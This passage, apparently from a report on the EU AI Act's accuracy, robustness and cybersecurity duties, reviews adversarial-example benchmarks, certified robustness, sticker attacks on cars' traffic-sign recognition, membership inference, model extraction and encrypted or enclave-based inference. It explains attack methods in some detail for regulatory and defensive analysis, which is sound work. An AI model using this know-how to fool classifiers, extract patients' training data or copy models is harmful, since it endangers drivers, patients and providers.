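| MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The 2021 defence added a component to an existing model that had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the addition appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost five percentage points. Testers then attacked the defended model with adversarial examples made for the original model, and its robust accuracy fell below 66.56%.

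Sometimes an attack does more damage simply by running longer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences that clean up images of web pages before an AI agent uses them. Running the attack longer lowered one defence's accuracy by 15 points and another's by 2.5, but the test used only 20 pages, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30. Lighter testing usually has a smaller effect on scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks and uses a quarter of the test images, which raises scores by about half a point.

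### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within a certain distance. The method of Cohen and colleagues, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. It doesn't certify the original classifier but a "smoothed" one, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture. The steps are:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels the copies, and the most common label is A.
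2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A. From this count, calculate a cautious lower limit for the true share, *p*A. The share of any other label, *p*B, can then be at most 1 − *p*A.
3. If *p*A is above one half, calculate the radius *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to the input with an ℓ2 distance below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label.

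The proof works because changing the picture moves every noisy copy by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of copies overlap heavily and most votes stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest. Its boundary is straight and perpendicular to the direction of the change, and after a move of distance *d* its share of votes for A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ). In the example, this share falls from 90% to 61% at a distance of 0.5, and to 50% at 0.64. Any other classifier that starts with 90% keeps at least as many votes at the same distance.

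Since the method relies on random samples, Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The radii are also small. On a picture with 3,072 values, 0.64 allows a change of just under 3 steps in every value. Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps would take a radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5 more than 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to agree. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

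| Noise σ | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the correct label and a certificate of at least the stated radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound, so the two together can closely estimate the true figure. RobustBench lists a small network, certified with a different method, with a lower bound of 32.24% from the proof and an upper bound of 32.64% from AutoAttack. These bounds are very close, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

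Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying one by a vote over 100 copies, without certifying the result, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker could raise that share, which would mean more manual checks and delays in a real system.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate does not show that the label is correct or that the picture is genuine. A skin-cancer program that labels every mole "benign" would get a certificate for each one, and an adversarial example can get one too. They add that certificates for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes are unlikely to cover rotations and do not apply to hidden triggers planted during training or to theft of the model. Certificates can even help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater"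 than security. This warning is fair for a live system, where nobody knows the correct label or whether the input is clean. In a laboratory test the tester knows both, and certified accuracy is still the only score in this field that a better attack cannot lower.

### Adversarial training and the best current scores

Smoothing is rare among the leading models. Most of them use adversarial training, which builds attacks into the training itself. For each picture, the training program first searches for the permitted change that increases the model's error most. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed picture. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

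average over the training pictures of max<sub>δ</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*),

where *L* measures the error. Each adjustment takes much more computing than usual because it contains a small attack.

The most common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories. The table compares RobustBench's leaders with an undefended model, an early adversarially trained model from 2018, and the model from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues). The ImageNet and ℓ2 figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

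| Benchmark and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | RobustBench leader | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
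| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Defences have improved a great deal since 2018, but changing each colour value by at most 3% still makes the leading model misclassify about one in five of the CIFAR-10 pictures it otherwise gets right. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still lists the same CIFAR-10 model first. The leading ImageNet and ℓ2 models both use MeanSparse. Its main CIFAR-10 score dropped by two points under a stronger attack, so the figures for these models may be slightly too high.

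### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Some argue that making a classifier resistant to manipulated inputs must reduce its accuracy on unaltered ones. Suppose a cat's outline identifies it correctly in 90% of pictures, and an attacker cannot change the outline. Hundreds of faint texture clues together identify it in 99%, but an attacker can reverse them all. A model that uses the texture clues is 99% accurate on unaltered pictures and 0% accurate under attack, while a model that relies on the outline alone is 90% accurate in both cases.

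Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy in all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards. On average, they scored 7.7 to 29.5 points lower than the best undefended model for each benchmark. Some of that gap arises because the defended models use older or smaller designs. Compared with undefended models of exactly the same design, they scored 4.0 to 14.0 points lower on average. Papers on defences rarely report this comparison, so a buyer who reads "84% clean accuracy" cannot tell how much the defence reduced accuracy.

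Nolte and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that robustness and accuracy do not conflict. People recognise the cat before and after the alteration, so the trade-off must be avoidable, at least for ordinary photographs. Both scores rose on CIFAR-10 between 2018 and 2024, and Wu and colleagues' model even has higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's undefended model.

That last comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because the undefended model has a different design and did not train on the 50 million synthetic pictures that Wu and colleagues used. The best undefended models reach 99.5% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' experiments do show that the synthetic pictures improved both clean and robust accuracy. A smaller version trained without them had 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy, compared with 94.4% and 73.8% when they made up 90% of the training data. With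 the data fixed, raising the weight given to robustness from 2 to 3 increased robust accuracy by 0.09 points but reduced clean accuracy by 0.86 points, and raising it further lowered both.

More data and computing soften the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but a provider with a fixed budget still faces it. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that all errors do equal harm and that every attack on an undefended model succeeds. The CIFAR-10 leader then makes fewer errors than RobustBench's undefended model once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs, and fewer than the best undefended model once they exceed about 7%.

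### Attacks on road signs

An attacker in a laboratory can edit the file that the model receives, but an attacker on the road can only change what the camera sees, and the car's other software processes the model's output before it affects the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from best-selling US brands. (In the EU, cars fall under Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 would not bind their makers directly.) The attacks were black-box, meaning that they did not rely on access to the inner workings of the cars' systems. The researchers used public models to design stickers, then put them on stop signs and speed limit signs to prevent the cars from recognising the signs.

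Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and the other two worked reliably. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks reported 51.6% on average. Wang and colleagues achieved similar or higher success than the original papers when they attacked the public models, so poor copies of the attacks do not explain the difference.

A likely reason is that the software keeps a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work every time the camera could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout in only 35% of passes. The memory also makes it easier for an attacker to get a false sign accepted, because a single mistake is enough. A fake with a 10% chance of fooling the camera at each of the ten moments would appear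 on the dashboard in 65% of passes.

A later experiment fits that reasoning. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate in making commercial systems display false signs, including a 5 km/h speed limit. Each scenario had only ten passes, on one sunny afternoon, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, a carmaker relying only on the 6.67% figure would have badly misjudged the danger of false signs.

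### What is an "appropriate" level?

No classifier in these tests withstands every attack, and the law does not require one to. Nolte and colleagues argue that "appropriate" cannot mean complete resistance, because nobody can anticipate every kind of attack and attackers adapt to each defence. An authority therefore needs another way to decide whether a model is good enough.

One option is to compare the model with the **best published defence**. Article 8 supports this by referring to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the standard would rise as research advances. But it is unclear which publication counts. RobustBench's leader on ImageNet has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0%, from a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Few makers of hospital software could train such a model. Matching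 the best defence may also leave too much risk where errors kill people, or reduce accuracy needlessly where nobody has a reason to attack.

An authority could instead judge the **residual risk of the whole system**, as Article 9 suggests. For example, fraudsters might submit 200 doctored scans a year to the lender whose model reads scanned bank statements. If the lender uses System A, the model has 70% robust accuracy, but the system also compares its result with figures obtained directly from the applicant's bank, which catches 90% of the false readings. About six frauds succeed (200 × 0.3 × 0.1). System B has a model with 85% robust accuracy but no such check, so about 30 succeed. An assessment of the whole system would rank A first, but one based on the model's robust accuracy alone would not.

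The weakness of this approach is that the provider has to estimate how attackers behave. Robust accuracy is an average over test pictures, but fraudsters can choose which picture to submit. If they have three statements to pick from and each independently has a 30% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 66%. A provider who assumes one random attempt per fraudster will underestimate the risk.

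A **fixed minimum score** would be the easiest to enforce and would leave providers no room for argument, but scores depend heavily on the task. With a minimum of 60%, the leading CIFAR-10 models would pass and every CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench would fail, simply because 100 categories are harder to tell apart than ten. With a minimum of 80% for the lender's scan reader, system B would pass and system A would fail, although five times as many frauds succeed against B.

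Residual risk fits the Act best, because Article 15 requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks. Published defences are still useful for checking the provider's reasoning. If ordinary adversarial training would have stopped half of the successful attacks at little cost, the provider should have to explain not using it. A minimum score makes sense only for one narrow type of product, and only if whoever sets it also sets the threat model.

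### How a threat model can make a weak model look compliant

A provider that chooses the threat model can often choose the result. The made-up cat classifier gives the same answer under any change of up to 3 steps out of 255 per colour value, but an attacker can change the answer with 4. A provider that tests at 3/255 can truthfully report that every attack on this picture failed.

The type of change matters as much as its size. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. Some researchers defend classifiers with diffusion models, image generators that can also remove noise from a picture before the classifier receives it. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard versions of this defence fell to 0.0% robust accuracy under an attack that uses broad, smooth changes. The attack does not keep to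 the usual distance limits, so a provider who tested only within them would have missed it.

A favourable assumption about what the attacker knows can have the same effect. A carmaker that ran only the 28 sticker tests in which the attack failed could declare that no attack had succeeded, even though the attack worked in the other two tests.

Reporting only the gap between clean and robust accuracy can also make a weak model look good, as it did for sepsis model B. The small certified network on RobustBench has a smaller gap than the CIFAR-10 leader (12 points against 20), but it misclassifies more than half of the ordinary pictures.

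An authority should therefore start with how an attacker could reach the model. Fraudsters targeting the lender can edit a statement, print it, scan it at an angle and try again under another name. A test of the scan reader should allow all of this, and it should assume that the fraudsters know how the model works if they could easily find out. If a provider instead declares "85% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255", the figure may be correct, but a bank that buys the system still won't know how many doctored statements will get through.

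## A model served from a rented cloud: keeping data and parameters confidential

Some attackers try to learn secret information from a model's answers, even correct ones, or from the computer that calculates them. Article 15(5) lists these confidentiality attacks alongside adversarial examples, such as scans doctored to make the model give a wrong answer. Many confidentiality attacks also fall under data protection law.

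Suppose a cancer clinic wants to know which patients are likely to respond to immunotherapy. It sends a summary of each patient's record, about 90 words long, to a model that a software company trained on the records of 10,000 earlier cancer patients. The model returns the probability that the patient will respond, such as 78%. The company has no data centre, so it runs the model on servers rented from a cloud host.

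| Who | What they can reach | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The servers' memory and disks | The patient's record, the prediction and the parameters |
| User of the service | The model's answers | Whether somebody's record was in the training data, or parts of that record |
| Competitor with a user account | The model's answers, in large numbers | The parameters, or enough to build a copy |

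The software company can read the records too. Encrypting the connection and the disks helps protect the records from eavesdroppers and thieves. But an ordinary model can only process unencrypted data, so the server has to decrypt each record in its memory, where the host could copy it.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has all or part of the record and submits it to the model as any other user would. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer suggests that the record was in the training data. Everyone in this training set had cancer, so learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

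To find out what counts as unusual, the attacker can train reference models, some with the record and some without it. Confidence is easier to compare on the logit scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a patient has a rare tumour. Models trained with her record average 3 on this scale (95% confidence), models trained without it average 1 (73%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker sets a threshold that only 1% of the models without her record exceed (the false-positive rate), 37% of the models with it will exceed it (the true-positive rate). For a patient with a common tumour, the averages might be 1.1 and 1.0, and the true-positive rate would be only 1.3%.

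Researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate because average accuracy can hide a dangerous attack. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 people whose records were in the training data and 1,000 whose records were not. Attack A flags 600 of the first group and 500 of the second, so it classifies 55% of the 2,000 people correctly. Attack B flags 50 of the first group and 1 of the second, so it classifies about 52% correctly. Attack A has the better average, but only 600 of the 1,100 people it flags were in the training data, compared with 50 of the 51 that attack B flags. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate fits the GDPR's test of whether somebody is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

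### Why some patients are more exposed than others

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for individual patients in seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms and emergency department records. They trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so for every record they could compare about 100 models trained with it and 100 trained without it. Their score is the probability that a model from the first group is more confident than one from the second:

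AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those without it. The patient with the rare tumour gets 0.92 and the one with the common tumour 0.53, where 0.5 is a pure guess.

Across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom the attack was almost always right. A patient's score is the highest among their records, so people with many records are more likely to score high. Even so, chance alone can't explain the extreme cases, because each estimate has a standard error of only about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5.

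Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of skin photographs, nobody scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model, and about one person in 10,000 did with a larger one. With a much larger model, first trained on 14 million everyday pictures, the share was one in 1,000 for small images and one in ten for sharper ones. The larger models were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues did not retune the training settings for each size, so some of the added memorisation may have been avoidable.

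Small groups were often overrepresented in the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared there more than twice as often as expected from their numbers. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared there nearly 13 times as often as expected, although the model's only task was to estimate breast density.

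These figures are for a well-equipped attacker. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model and no graphics processor (GPU), and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected differences between the hospitals.

Other evidence is mixed. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) compared 10,000 health records from a model's training data with 10,000 from outside it and found no significant difference. But this average could hide a few exposed patients, and the paper recommends testing individuals too. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) trained several models on the same images of skin lesions. An attack on the model that estimated age was close to guessing (0.521), but combining the answers of several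 models revealed much more. A provider who tests each model separately would miss this added risk.

### Rebuilding records and copying the model

Reconstruction attacks recover the content of training records. To attack a language model, the attacker generates many texts with it and looks for those to which it assigns a far higher probability than a reference model does. A sentence such as "the patient was admitted with fever" is likely under both models, but one containing an unusual name and a rare diagnosis should be likely only under a model that memorised it. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review, reports that models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common ones.

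The second step is membership inference on generated text, so the same score applies. If 40 of 1,000 generated texts are real training records, and the attacker flags 20 of them along with 1 of the 960 invented texts, the true-positive rate is 50% at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The score leaves out real records that the model never generated, so testers also count how much of the training data the attacker recovered.

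Model extraction targets the parameters. The three queries that revealed the small credit model would not be enough for a neural network, but a competitor can send it thousands of records and train a copy on the outputs. Testers measure how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs and how many queries the copy took, since true and false positives don't apply here. A copy that agrees 95% of the time after 5,000 queries is a more serious leak than one that needs five million queries to agree as often.

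### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's data, and let *S* be any set of models that training could produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ.

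A small ε means that adding or removing the person's data hardly changes the result. δ is a small extra allowance, often around one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *D* include the patient and *D*′ leave her out, and let *S* contain every model for which the attacker would answer "she was in the training data". The left-hand probability is then the true-positive rate, and the right-hand one is the false-positive rate. Therefore

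true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, ε = 1 allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%. With ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit, since a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "she was not" gives a ceiling of 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful. Real attacks usually fall below the ceiling, so a model with ε = 8 may still resist them, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

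The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Many developers protect each record separately. If a patient contributed three records, ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 3 for the patient, and the limit on the patient's risk rises from 2.7% to about 20%. With five records there is practically no limit. The mammography data contained about 18 images per woman. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients' risk exceeded the record-level limit at ε = 1, and they recommend protecting all of a patient's records together instead.

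Training programs achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on every adjustment of the parameters and adding random noise. This reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. Suppose a study publishes only the share of patients who responded to a drug. Adding or removing one patient changes the count of responders by at most 1, and the standard noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 patients. That noise shifts the share by about 0.01 percentage points among 10,000 patients, but by about 7 points among 20 patients with a rare tumour. A model learns many such patterns from the same data under a single ε, so each needs more noise.

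For whole models, the accuracy lost to differential privacy varies a great deal. In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no outside images. It reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with about 95% for RobustBench's undefended model. Starting from a model already trained on public images removed most of the loss.

Knolle and colleagues expect strong protection to cause little loss of accuracy in medical models, but argue that some trade-off is inevitable for rare diseases, because a model has to fit unusual records to recognise unusual patients. Their accuracy results for private training are averages across diagnoses, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost for small groups of patients. According to *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, private training can preserve fairness or erode it. A provider who uses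 private training therefore needs to repeat the accuracy tests for each group.

### Homomorphic encryption

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but not the patient whose record the clinic sends to the server. Homomorphic encryption protects that patient because the server computes on the encrypted record, which only the clinic can decrypt.

The usual scheme for neural networks, CKKS, can only add and multiply, so developers approximate every other function with a polynomial. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is close to e<sup>*x*</sup> when *x* is 0.5 (1.63 instead of 1.65) but far off when *x* is 5 (18.5 instead of 148). Developers therefore have to estimate in advance how large the values inside the model will get, and an unusual patient's data could produce values outside that range. Each multiplication also uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further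 calculation. A slow step called bootstrapping restores it.

The clinic doesn't have to trust the host or the software company with the record, but it does have to trust them to run the right calculation, because most of these systems assume that whoever operates the server may try to read the data but will follow the protocol. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, a system for running a language model on encrypted text. They treat the length of the text and the run time as public, and do not consider side channels, which are indirect clues such as power use. They also leave the model's parameters unencrypted on the server, so the clinic's host could copy them.

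*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small language model that could plausibly handle the clinic's summaries, in 15 seconds on one H100 GPU and 4.9 seconds on eight. Larger models take much longer. Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 just to process a prompt of 128 tokens (roughly 90 words). *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token of the answer, so a reply of 200 tokens would take about five and a half hours.

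Some designs save time by letting the client decrypt intermediate results, process them and encrypt them again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) still measured 1.86 hours per example with the client's help. It also warns that a client who sees these intermediate results can work out the parameters piece by piece with ordinary regression. This makes the company's model easier to steal, even though the patient's data are safer.

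### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation builds on secret sharing, the method that hid the borrower's debt share. Secret sharing makes addition easy, but neural networks also require repeated checks of whether numbers are negative. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) shows why these checks are hard. In its example, numbers wrap around at 256, so 251 stands for −5. One server holds the share 201. If the other holds 60, the sum is 261, which wraps around to 5. If the other holds 50, the sum is 251, or −5. The first server holds 201 in both cases, so it can't determine the sign without exchanging messages with the other server.

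Because of these messages, prediction time depends on the network. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-Base in 1.15 seconds on two servers with one GPU each, and projects 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower one. Sending 0.89 gigabytes takes only about 2 of the 9.9 seconds, and waiting for replies takes most of the rest. Each prediction also uses up 13.7 gigabytes of random key material prepared in advance, so a clinic running one prediction for each of 200 patients would need 2.7 terabytes a day.

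The record stays private only if the two servers don't combine their shares, so renting both from the same host would remove that protection. Many systems also need a trusted dealer to prepare the key material. The servers' operators can still see roughly how long the input is and how many inputs arrive together.

A hybrid method uses homomorphic encryption for the large multiplications and multi-party computation for the rest. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took about two minutes to run BERT-Base this way on a local network, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for ordinary inference.

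| Method, BERT-Base | Hardware | Time for one short text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | One A100 GPU | 0.0045 s |
| Multi-party computation (*FuseFSS*) | Two GPUs | 3.4 to 9.9 s, including the projected network time |
| Homomorphic encryption (*TurboFHE*) | One H100 GPU | 15 s |
| Hybrid (Zhu and colleagues) | One A100 GPU | About 126 s |

The methods ran on different hardware, so small gaps between them mean little, but all are about 750 to 28,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A model designed for encryption can be much faster. Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition with a small model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In large batches, it averaged under 10 milliseconds per prediction. The competition treated the parameters as public, which the software company would not accept, and did not time the dealer's preparation.

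Encryption can also change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of BERT's functions with approximations, and accuracy on three language tests fell by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The largest drop amounts to seven answers out of 277. The company would have to declare the accuracy of the encrypted version, because the clinic uses that version.

### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. Data stay encrypted in the server's main memory, and only the chip can decrypt them. The host's staff and operating system can switch the enclave off but are not supposed to be able to read its contents.

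Before sending a record, the clinic needs to know that it is dealing with a real enclave that runs the right software. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The clinic's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
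4. If both are correct, the two sides set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

Unlike the usual forms of homomorphic encryption, an enclave can hide the model's parameters from the host as well as the data. But the clinic has to trust the chip maker, and somebody has to check that the approved software doesn't leak data. The host can still see when records arrive and how large they are, and memory access patterns may reveal more.

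Enclaves are by far the fastest option. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured 4% to 8% less throughput on H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that requests took 21% longer with a smaller language model and 27% longer with a larger one. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% relative to normal operation, though the paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower figure. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found an overhead of 1% to 3% for a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their result would explain why the other measurements differ so much. Attestation itself seems to add little overhead, since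 *EnclaveX* (2026) added a layer for it and measured no further slowdown.

In 2025, several academic teams broke enclaves from the leading chip makers by attaching cheap hardware between a server's processor and its memory. Some extracted the keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off a fake enclave as a real one. The manufacturers answered mainly that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access. That is fair, but it leaves the clinic exposed to its host, which has such access. An enclave protects well against a curious administrator or a hacker working remotely, but the clinic also has to rely on locked server rooms, audits and the contract to protect it against a dishonest host.

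### What encryption leaves open

None of these three methods stops leaks through the model's answers. A user of an encrypted service receives the same "78%" as before and can use it for membership inference or to train a copy. The company also can't read the inputs, so the clinic would have to run the drift tests that helped to monitor the sepsis model.

*FuseFSS* recommends controlling who has access, limiting the number of queries and checking any outputs that users are meant to see. The company can do the first two without reading any data. If a clinic with 200 patients a day suddenly sends 50,000 queries, the number alone is suspicious. Query limits do less against membership inference, where one query per target can be enough. Differential privacy is a stronger defence against that attack than a query limit.

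### Which laws apply

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European cybersecurity standard, classifies membership inference, model inversion (a form of reconstruction) and model extraction as confidentiality attacks that exploit outputs, responses or interfaces. Differential privacy and query limits therefore fit Article 15(5) best.

A host that reads the server's memory fits the first sentence of paragraph 5 less well. That sentence concerns attempts to alter a system, and the host alters nothing. The host is also authorised to run the servers.

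The GDPR fills most of that gap for patient data. Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing. Article 25 requires whoever decides how and why to use the data, here the clinic, to build in protection from the start. The software company has the same duty for its training data, which differential privacy can help it meet. Article 32 requires security that fits the risk and names encryption as one possible measure. It binds the clinic, and also the company and the host, which process data on the clinic's behalf. Encrypted inference and enclaves are ways of meeting Articles 5(1)(f) and 32. None of these provisions protects the parameters as a business secret.

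However, the parameters may themselves contain personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data from it or obtain such data through queries, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities decide case by case, and the Opinion mentions differential privacy and tests against membership inference among the relevant evidence.

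The Opinion sets no numerical limit, but the patient-level results make some claims of anonymity hard to defend. If an attack is almost always right about one patient in ten, the risk is not negligible, even if the attack's average success rate is low. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* points out that detecting membership does not by itself prove a privacy risk, especially when the training data carry no names. That defence is reasonable for a model trained on the general population, but not for one trained only on cancer patients, where membership reveals the diagnosis. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR also applies to its parameters, and their theft by a competitor may be a personal data breach.

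In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the people in it. The case concerned pseudonymised comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. By the court's reasoning, encrypted records might not be personal data for a host that has no key. They would still be personal data for the clinic, so its duties would not change.

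### Could the "state of the art" require encrypted inference?

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR require organisations to consider the state of the art, the cost and the risk. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. The GDPR articles don't include that qualifier, so a measure might count as state of the art under the GDPR before it does under the AI Act.

Slowness is becoming a weaker reason to avoid encrypted inference. A leading system published in 2025 needed 602 seconds for BERT-Base on an A100 GPU, and *TurboFHE* now runs the same design in 24.6 seconds on that type of GPU. At 15 seconds per record on an H100, processing the clinic's 200 daily patients would take 50 minutes. That wait is acceptable for an immunotherapy decision but not for a sepsis alert.

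The bigger obstacle is that cryptographic inference is still immature. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and protect AI services, finds that it always needs the provider's cooperation and that most evaluations cover models no larger than BERT. Most systems also assume that the servers follow the protocol. The draft standard would let a provider use alternatives where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided it gives a justification in the technical documentation.

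For now, the law is therefore unlikely to require encrypted inference in general. Regulators are more likely to expect enclaves, because hosts already offer them and they slow the service by tens of per cent at most. A company that sends cancer records to a rented server without an enclave should be able to explain why. Regulators could first come to expect encrypted inference where the model is small, the data are sensitive, nobody needs the answer within seconds and the host is not trustworthy enough for an enclave.

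An authority could also ask why the record has to leave the clinic. A model the size of BERT-Base runs on an ordinary computer, so the clinic could run it itself and send nothing to a host. The software company may refuse because the clinic would then have the parameters. Keeping the parameters secret is a legitimate commercial interest, but the company would have to explain why it justifies the added risk to patients' data.

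## The draft European standards: turning the duties into tests

In every case so far, the provider has had to choose its own metrics, attacks and thresholds, because Article 15 contains none. Harmonised standards are supposed to take over part of that work. The most detailed public information concerns the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.)

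### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and later revised the request to fit the adopted text. The request treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats statistical accuracy as only one possible metric. A standard that only required providers to report the share of correct predictions would therefore not fulfil the request.

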